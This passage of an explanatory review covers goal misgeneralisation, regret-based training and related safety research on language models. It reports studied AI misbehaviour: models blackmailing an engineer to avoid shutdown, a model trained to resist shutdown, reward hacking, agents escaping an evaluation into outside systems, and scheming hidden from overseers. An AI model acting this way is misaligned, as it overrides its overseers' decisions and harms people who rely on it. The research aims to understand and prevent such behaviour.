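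Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history with good accuracy. If such predictions worked for larger systems, designers could look for likely proxies before deployment. So far the evidence comes from 8-by-8 mazes, but it may be relevant to language models, which also go through several stages of training.

### How training can accept a proxy goal

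The CoinRun result leaves open how many revealing levels training needs, and whether a program could find them when the designer does not know what to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this problem mathematically. A level is one complete configuration of the environment, such as a maze with its walls and objects in particular positions. For simplicity, they assume that returns run from 0 to 1.

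In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the far right is an example. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return for the intended goal by more than C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

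Regret, in their work, is a policy's shortfall against the best policy for the same level θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. For a mixture of levels, regret is the average over the mixture.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected return over a fixed mixture of training levels. Real training never reaches the exact maximum, so suppose it may end with any policy within ε of it. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible return there by more than βC. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε.

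The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. An adversary, in practice a computer program, chooses the mixture of levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is smallest:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any mixture of the available levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimum falls short by at most ε in deployment. Since the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy could be optimal on all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has regret of at most ε on whatever mixture the adversary chooses, and the deployment mixture is one of those it could have chosen.

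If α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, a policy that pursues the proxy goal and loses more than 0.8 on every distinguishing level has an average training loss between 0.008 and 0.01. In deployment, nine levels in ten are distinguishing, so it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average. Minimax training rules out this policy because an adversary could present only distinguishing levels and push its regret above 0.8, more than forty times the tolerance.

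| Policy | Average shortfall in training | Average shortfall in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the proxy goal | 0.008 to 0.01 | More than 0.72 |
| Accepted by minimax regret | At most 0.02 | At most 0.02 |

The policy with the wrong goal may even have the better training score, so comparing scores would not expose it.

More thorough ordinary training could also help, but it would take much more training when the distinguishing levels are rare. A policy with an average shortfall of ε in training can have a shortfall of up to ε/α on those levels. Keeping that upper limit to 0.02 when α is 0.01 would require an average shortfall of at most 0.0002, a hundred times smaller than the tolerance in the example.

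The first theorem shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. Whether training produces the bad policy depends on what the network learns most easily. Regret counts lost return whatever the cause, so the second theorem limits losses from incompetence as well as from misgeneralised goals. The paper also proves a converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of the minimax regret solution.

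The adversary maximises regret rather than minimising return, which matters because an adversary that looks for low returns can choose mazes where walls block the way to the reward. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the policy being trained learns nothing from it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising return in one of their mazes, for most training mixtures about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary kept were impossible to solve. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that measures regret correctly gains nothing by choosing it.

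### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three games in which a simulated mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 cells.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
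| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The labels are approximate. In some mazes with the cheese away from the corner, for instance, the mouse cannot reach the cheese at all.

The study compared three ways of choosing training levels. Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. Robust prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and returns to them. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these alterations could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the mixture, with 0 and 100 per cent also tested for comparison.

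With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. These were failures of goal rather than competence, since the policies performed well on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels.

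The necessary share of distinguishing levels depends on how prominent the proxy is in the input, so these thresholds are not general. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When the researchers reduced the six to one, even domain randomisation was fairly reliable with very small shares of distinguishing levels. A designer who has not identified the proxy cannot measure its prominence.

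Regret-based training usually did better. In Cheese in the Corner, every version learned the intended goal when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. The adversary had increased the share of distinguishing levels in the policy's training, as the theory suggests it should.

Longer training with domain randomisation was a weaker substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually learned the intended goal after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

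### Where regret-based training failed

The replay method can only reuse levels it has already drawn. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, it had few or none to store, and the mouse went back to pursuing the proxy goal. ACCEL could prevent this even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, but only if the researchers let it make changes that could separate the two goals, by moving the cheese or changing the numbers of keys and chests.

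The other difficulty was measuring regret, which requires knowing the best possible return on a level. That return is normally unknown, so the practical estimate uses the highest return achieved on that level during training. If no policy has yet done well there, the estimated regret is low, and the adversary moves on from a level it should keep. In Keys and Chests, policies were unlikely to do well on distinguishing levels by chance, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

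The researchers also tried ACCEL with the true best return, which they calculated separately for each maze. This version was reliable in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tested. The calculation was feasible only because the mazes were small. In Keys and Chests, it required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the adversary's choice is always within η of the highest regret, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall rises from ε to ε + η. Small errors by the adversary therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly, but large ones leave it of little use. For example, if the adversary finds only levels with zero regret and misses others with a regret of 0.8, η is at least 0.8.

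Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current methods rely on regret estimates that fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Their own estimate did better in experiments, especially when combined with a new way of generating levels. It would help with goal misgeneralisation if the levels it identifies include those that separate the two goals. But a maze can be very hard without separating them, for example if a long, winding path leads to cheese in the usual corner.

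### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The second theorem requires a reliable reward on the rare levels. Suppose the engineer adds flooded streets to the rover's simulator but scores them with reward function A, under which water is harmless, instead of the correct function, C. Taking the long dry route then counts as a mistake, so a regret-maximising adversary will keep presenting such maps until the rover drives through the water. Training on more flooded maps would only make the rover do this more consistently.

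Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in them. This problem is central when the objective is inferred from demonstrations, because the demonstrations don't determine the reward for water. Minimax regret can make a policy pursue the reward it is given, but the designer still has to supply that reward.

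The system must also be able to train on distinguishing levels before deployment. This is easy in a maze and often feasible in a simulator, but a simulator may reproduce a flood badly or not at all. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the paper says other assumptions may be necessary, such as access to an expert the system can ask for help.

A related assumption is that the space of levels includes the new situations the agent will face. The guarantee covers every mixture of levels in that space, however rare they were in training, but nothing outside it. The result is therefore most useful for situations that are rare but foreseeable in kind, and offers much less protection against those that nobody thought to represent.

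Finally, the policy must be able to tell which level it is in. Suppose two houses look identical from the street, but the rover must use the left door at one and the right door at the other, and the wrong door loses the whole return of 1. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5 at either house, and no policy has a smaller worst case. The minimax criterion therefore does not reward reducing regret on other maps below 0.5, even if those maps are fully visible and easy. The paper proves a weaker bound that adds this gap to ε. If the deployment maps contain no such pair of houses, the permitted shortfall rises from 0.02 to 0.52. According to the paper, a stricter rule could fix this by continuing to reduce regret elsewhere once the worst case cannot improve.

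### Whether a small regret is safe

Even if all the assumptions hold, regret is an awkward measure of safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a shortfall from the best possible result does not show whether a system did harm. They instead compare performance with a baseline, the expected return if nobody deploys the system. Suppose the best possible return is 0.99. If the baseline is 0.6, a system with a regret of 0.3 is still clearly better than no system. If the baseline is 0.98, a system with a regret of 0.02 leaves people slightly worse off.

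A system can fall below the baseline without causing a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. To measure how serious a loss is, they add an orthogonal value, which is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to what people want. One can picture this as a world without the improvements that people have made. The further a system's performance falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic the loss is.

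Expected regret can hide a rare disaster, just as the average return over the rover's hundred deliveries can. If a perfect run returns 1, an expected regret of at most 0.02 still allows a policy to lose the entire return in 2 of every 100 runs, provided the other runs are perfect.

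## How language models extend what they were taught

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has many more ways to go wrong than a mouse in a maze, because it may receive a request about almost anything. Its developers can train it on only a tiny share of possible requests, and they have to find out by experiment what it learns from those examples.

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with the desired responses, so it is behavioural cloning applied to text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which are scored, and training favours those that score higher. Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves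 harmfully or deceptively in ways its developers did not intend.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, an effect they named and first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response that consisted of code with a security flaw and no warning to the user. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

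The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers included claims that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and others included dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

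Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it either when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied with them, but did not show the same misbehaviour elsewhere.

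The second control is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the request changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intent the examples imply. Flawed code fits an assistant that does as it is told if the user asked for it, but if the user asked for ordinary code, it fits an assistant that is willing to harm people who trust it. Such an assistant would also give bad advice about medicine or marriage.

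The third control matters for testing because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. A test that counted only refusals would have missed the problem.

The effect does not depend on code. Betley and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy of the model on the 14,927 sequences, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when the format of the question resembled the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in the form of a Python program also raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A low rate on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another format.

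### Competing explanations

Training on insecure code can make a language model misaligned even if the model was never trained to be a well-behaved assistant. Betley and colleagues found this with a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that had only been through pretraining. A popular hypothesis had blamed assistant training, because a model that has learned the difference between good and bad assistants might easily switch from one to the other.

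A more promising explanation is that the same internal features of a network drive many kinds of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, and unrelated questions then activated it. In the same study, misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples reduced it considerably.

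In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from narrow training varied across questions. They could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its internal activity on them before that training. This suggests that the outcome depends on associations already in the model as well as on the new examples.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20 per cent figure is therefore less reliable than the difference between the insecure-code model and its controls.

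### How the framing of a task changes the lesson

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a training score, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning can reward this by accident. A model that learns to cheat this way might learn a trick that applies only to coding tests, or something much broader.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as an example of a broad lesson. In that study, a model learned to reward hack under one system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and continued to do so under other prompts, including some that explicitly prohibited it.

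If the apparent intent of the examples matters, developers may be able to change what a model learns from them by changing the instructions during training. In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, so that a model producing it is following instructions, as in the second control for insecure code. They remove the request when they use the model. Work that Anthropic published in 2025 cites parallel studies in which this method prevented emergent misalignment and reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It also reports that developers may struggle to pick an effective prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

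Zhao and colleagues tried to predict how far a lesson would spread. They took two small open models and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and reward hacking. They trained a separate copy for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 in all. For each copy they calculated

narrowness = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

where B is the rate or strength of the behaviour under a given prompt, and the average leaves out prompts that ask for the behaviour. If a model cheats in 60 per cent of cases under its training prompt and in 10 per cent under the others, the narrowness is 50 points and most of the lesson has stayed where it was taught.

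Behaviour learned under an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour learned under a prompt that called for an unusual character tended to stay confined to that prompt. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the network's internal activity from its default state. Behaviour learned under prompts that moved it further tended to spread less, with a correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. They conclude that a default character underlies all the others, and that training which alters the default also affects the characters built on it.

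To test whether the correlation was causal, they also ran an intervention. They first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then taught it to hack rewards under that prompt. The narrowness of the reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

Instructions given at the time of use did not reliably undo behaviour that a model had learned as its default. Zhao and colleagues trained one model to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, after which it accepted all of them. When a prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26 per cent, whereas the original model accepted none. Penalising drift from a reference character during training worked much better against reward hacking, which fell from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested, while the model still became more accurate at its task.

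### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers blame safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests required the models to act on their own with software tools. They believe the models fell back in this unfamiliar setting on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

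The researchers first tried to correct the behaviour by training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved properly, but this helped surprisingly little. They then changed the responses so that the assistant also discussed its values and why it would not give in to the temptation to misbehave.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned choices, average of three tests |
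|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct action | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, correct action with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the last row, a user asks the assistant for advice, perhaps about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the assistant gives a considered answer. The assistant never faces a temptation itself. This set contained about 3 million tokens (pieces of text), compared with 85 million in the row above.

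The models in the last two rows have almost the same score, but the one trained on advice did better in a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very unlike the tests. Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore make the test a poor measure of behaviour in other situations.

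Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of this material targeted the blackmail test, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether models trained on accounts of AIs turning against people come to behave in the same way.

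Explaining why an action is right seems to help a model recognise other situations that call for it. But the responses that gave reasons also differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were written. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a much simpler behaviour, for which these differences are easier to control. They taught a small model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects.

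Trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers to the new questions. When each training response also stated that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate was 94.5 per cent. Adding a sentence unrelated to boxes instead, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", produced a rate of 62.5 per cent, so the rule's content may not account for the whole increase. The researchers cannot explain why this sentence had such a large effect. Other filler sentences had smaller effects.

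Reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained versions of a model to argue against being shut down. The version trained on the fullest first-person arguments for staying in operation resisted shutdown most strongly in new scenarios. In one scenario, it worked for a university help desk and kept recommending that it stay available during a change of accounts, although the user had repeatedly asked only for a short note.

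### How far and how long good behaviour carries over

Several other studies found that good behaviour spread beyond its training material. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. Behaviour improved across dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-on components on texts consistent with a constitution. The components made models better at resisting attempts to extract harmful content, although the training texts contained no harmful requests. Strengthening this defence made the models somewhat less willing to help with harmless requests.

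Training can also teach models how to reason about whatever principles they are given at the time of use, which is the method *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes. On principles absent from training, judges preferred the trained models' responses in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons with models given the principles in a system prompt, depending on the model. This is good evidence of transfer, but it does not show how often the trained models break the principles, because a preferred response can still break one.

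Later training can also undo what a model has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two versions of a model on harmless, unrelated material. Other researchers had already trained both versions to follow a written philosophy, which had made them less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. One version had been trained only on example responses, and the other had first been trained on documents about the philosophy. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88 per cent of its improvement and the second 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, but a developer who trains a model further after testing it needs to test it again.

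### Acting within authorised scope

In the blackmail tests, models sometimes pursued the goal they had been given, but by means that nobody had authorised. In one scenario, a company had told its AI to serve American interests, and the AI then learned that an executive named Kyle planned to decommission it. Kutasov and colleagues quote reasoning in which a model concluded that it could not serve those interests once it was switched off, so it should use Kyle's affair as leverage.

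Authorised scope is the set of actions that a person with the right to decide has permitted a system to take. If A(s) stands for the permitted actions in state s, a policy stays within scope when

π(a | s) = 0 for every action a outside A(s).

Reward is not part of this condition, so a system can stay within scope while pursuing the wrong goal, or pursue the right goal and go out of scope. Suppose the rover's operator has permitted it to use only public streets, and one of them floods. A rover that cuts through a private garden to reach the customer is pursuing the right goal but exceeding its scope. The rover that learned to drive to the end of the street can stay within scope by keeping to public streets, even if it never makes a delivery.

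If a rover's goal included everything the operator cares about, the rover would know that the operator does not want it to trespass. But it would have to work out what the operator would mind in every new situation, which is the problem that demonstrations leave unsolved. Permission is often easier to check, because the operator can state it without explaining the reasons. It can also change at any time, so the same route becomes acceptable if the owner of the garden gives permission.

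Permissions also have to cover new situations. Nobody told the rover whether it could use a car park, a footpath or a stranger's drive. The operator could allow everything that isn't forbidden, but would then have to foresee everything the rover shouldn't do. Forbidding everything that isn't mentioned would stop the rover at the first closed road. In practice, people rely on shared conventions about what a task includes, and a system has to learn these from examples too.

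After training on ethical advice, a model in the same blackmail scenario reasoned that the company's chief executive had approved the decommissioning and that the new leadership was entitled to its own priorities. It decided to comply even though this conflicted with its assigned goal. Kutasov and colleagues had not taught it a list of forbidden acts, so this is some evidence that respect for legitimate authority can carry over to new cases.

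In 2026 OpenAI's agents exceeded their scope in several incidents. In the largest, they escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into outside systems (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). That September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to act beyond its authorisation without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become less likely to leave tasks unfinished. Persistence helps an agent overcome ordinary obstacles, but it can also lead the agent to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to overcome.

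### What behaviour can show about a learned objective

Experiments of this kind can refute a claim about what a model has learned. If GPT-4o had learned only to write insecure code when asked for code, its answers about boredom and marriage would not have changed. Confirming a claim is harder. A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle may have learned to respect legitimate decisions, or never to threaten anyone, or to behave well in stories that look like tests. To distinguish the first two possibilities, a researcher could change the story so that an intruder orders the shutdown and the model can stop it by legitimate means. A model that defers only to legitimate decisions could then object, while a rule against threats would allow the model either to object or to comply.

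The last possibility is the most awkward, because a test cannot easily show how a model behaves when it does not suspect that it is being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls awareness of being tested a standing confounder in tests for scheming, where a model hides its misbehaviour from its overseers. In the 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on training models not to scheme, for example, less misbehaviour in a test may partly reflect better recognition of tests. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning. In one such check, these signs appeared in 6 to 23 per cent of episodes for the ordinary models, but in at most 1 per cent for a model trained to scheme. A lack of stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model does not suspect a test.

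A model's account of its own values is also a kind of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that, even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A stated reason can influence the rest of a response without describing a lasting goal. In the boxing experiment, starting a response with the sentence about boxes made the model more likely to use one.

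Some models of this kind may not have a single objective. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers are diffuse and serve no apparent goal. On their test questions, about four in five of the insecure-code model's answers were not misaligned, which would be strange for a system whose objective was to cause harm. The mouse that ran to the corner was much easier to interpret because it kept going to the same place.

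Zhao and colleagues replaced parts of a trained model's internal activity with the corresponding activity from before training and measured how much of the new behaviour disappeared. Broadly learned behaviour depended more on activity at the marker that begins every response, while narrowly learned behaviour depended more on activity at the system prompt. Developers could use this difference to tell when trained behaviour is likely to spread to other situations, even if nobody knows what objective, if any, the model has learned.

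## Safety as doing only what the demonstrator might do

Because it is hard to tell what objective a trained system has learned, some researchers instead define a system as safe if it avoids whatever a trusted demonstrator would never do. For example, if a rover's operator would never drive it into deep water, the rover must not drive there either, even if its inferred objective treats water as harmless.

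The trust placed in the demonstrator can be quite narrow. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) assume only that the demonstrator avoids the particular bad outcomes that worry the designers. An operator who is often late and sometimes scratches the rover can still set a good example for avoiding floods.

A perfect copy of this operator would meet the standard, but it would also be late and scratch the rover. Most proposals therefore let the system pursue a reward as long as its behaviour stays close to a base policy. The base policy is either one the designers trust or an imitation of someone they trust. How much protection this gives depends on the measure of closeness and on whether the base policy is the trusted person or only a model of that person.

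### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple compromise between copying a person and maximising a score, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected return and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions. If q is 0.05 and the demonstrator faced the same choice 1,000 times, the quantilizer would keep the 50 choices with the highest expected return and pick one at random.

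Write b(a) for the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability. Actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy, so the quantilizer divides by q to make its own probabilities add up to one:

Q(a) = b(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and Q(a) = 0 for the rest.

An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is less than b(a)/q. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that the designers forgot to put in the reward function. Then

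expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) c(a) = (base policy's expected cost)/q.

Suppose a policy copied from the operator takes a flooded route 0.1 per cent of the time, and the rover's inferred reward treats water as harmless, so that flooded short cuts score best. A rover that maximises this reward always takes a flooded route, while a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so at most 0.1/0.05 = 2 per cent of the time. The designers do not have to know that water is the problem, because the quantilizer makes any outcome at most 1/q = 20 times as likely as the copied policy does.

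No strategy gets more reward than a quantilizer under the same bound. If a strategy chooses some action a with probability above b(a)/q, it breaks the bound when the cost falls entirely on that action. So a strategy that meets the bound for all costs must keep the probability of every action a at or below b(a)/q. It gets the most reward by giving the best-scoring actions their full allowance first, as a quantilizer does.

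A simpler form of restraint is to accept any plan that scores above some threshold, but a system that does this may accept a plan to build a second system that maximises without restraint. A quantilizer chooses at random from the base policy's higher-scoring plans, so, as MIRI points out, it will rarely choose this plan if the base policy rarely does.

The guarantee depends on what the reward function leaves out. The essay *when to use quantilization* divides the value of an action into a visible part, which the system can score, and a hidden part, which it cannot. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and the base policy's expected hidden loss is at most k, then the quantilizer's is at most k/q. But if hidden losses have a known upper bound, maximising the visible score may be better.

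If the hidden part can be a large gain as well as a large loss, copying the base policy is the only approach that gives any guarantee. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions do 10 points of hidden good and half do 10 points of hidden harm, so the average is zero. A visible score that favours the harmful half could make a quantilizer choose only from that half, and its average would be −10. If the good and harm were a million points instead of 10, the quantilizer's average would fall to minus a million, while the base policy's would still be zero.

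### Limiting the distance from a base policy

Researchers more often measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a base policy b it is

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/b(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If someone watches the actions of π without knowing whether π or b is producing them, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence they get that it is π. For a sequence of actions, the evidence adds up over the whole sequence.

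KL regularisation means training a system to earn reward while penalising or limiting its KL divergence from a base policy. It is a common way to fine-tune language models, with the pretrained model as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models used it.

KL divergence is useful here because a finite limit on it rules out any action to which the base policy b gives zero probability. A policy that takes such an action has an infinite KL divergence from b. Some other measures lack this property, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let a policy move 10 percentage points of probability to an action that b never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions that maximise the reward gain probability under such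 a limit, which is a problem when maximising the reward is dangerous.

A KL limit can restrict rare but possible actions much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a KL divergence from its base policy of at most log 20, or about 3 nats. But a KL limit of 3 nats would allow the rover to take a flooded route about 53 per cent of the time, while the quantilizer would allow at most 2 per cent. The KL limit would have to be about 0.04 nats to hold the rover to 2 per cent.

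A similar-looking rule subtracts a penalty from each action's score according to how improbable the action is under the base policy, then takes the action with the highest total. This rule doesn't give the same protection, because the system tends to settle on one fixed action, as the essay on quantilization notes, and all the hidden loss may lie in that action.

### Close to the imitator but not to the person

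The operator cannot supply a probability for every action in every situation, so in practice the base policy is a model trained on the operator's behaviour. This makes the guarantee much weaker, because a policy that stays close to the model may not stay close to the operator.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with two coins. One represents the trusted person and always lands tails, and the other represents the imitator and lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time. The imitator is very accurate by the usual measure, since KL(person‖imitator) = −log 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the system sometimes lands heads and the person never does.

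The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. Training an imitator on a person's actions makes KL(person‖imitator) small, which mainly ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to what the person does. Giving a small probability to actions the person would never take increases this divergence very little. A system that optimises for reward can then make those actions much more likely.

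### Why more demonstrations do not close the gap

The imitator's small errors matter most in novel situations. Cohen and colleagues show this for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every computer program that could be producing the data. Each program's prior probability is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs start out more probable. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities. The imitator predicts the person's next action by averaging all the programs' predictions, weighted by probability.

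Their first theorem concerns a system whose base policy is this imitator. When something simple happens for the first time, there is a policy that has nearly the highest possible expected return and a small KL divergence from the imitator.

1. Take any program that fits the operator's behaviour so far, such as one that always avoids hazards.
2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as a flood on the rover's route.
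3. Write a second program that copies the first until the event happens and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible.
4. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These describe the event, the reward function and the target return, and include a fixed amount of code for finding a good policy.
5. The two programs have made identical predictions up to now, so the demonstrations cannot favour either. The second still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the first.
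6. The same is true of every program that fits, so when the flood comes, at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability goes to pursuing the reward. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most about Δ bits.

Suppose Δ is 20, which is unrealistically small but easy to work with. Sampling actions from the imitator would produce the reward-seeking policy about once in a million floods. A system trained for reward can follow that policy every time, with a total divergence from the imitator of 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over its lifetime. The total stays this small because the first few unusual actions make the programs that predicted them much more probable, so the imitator then assigns higher probability to similar actions.

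The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. A thousand more hours of dry driving would leave the two programs tied, because they disagree only about floods. Extra data help only by using up the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, with the complexity of the simplest event still to come growing more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets, but their cars still meet road conditions that nobody has recorded.

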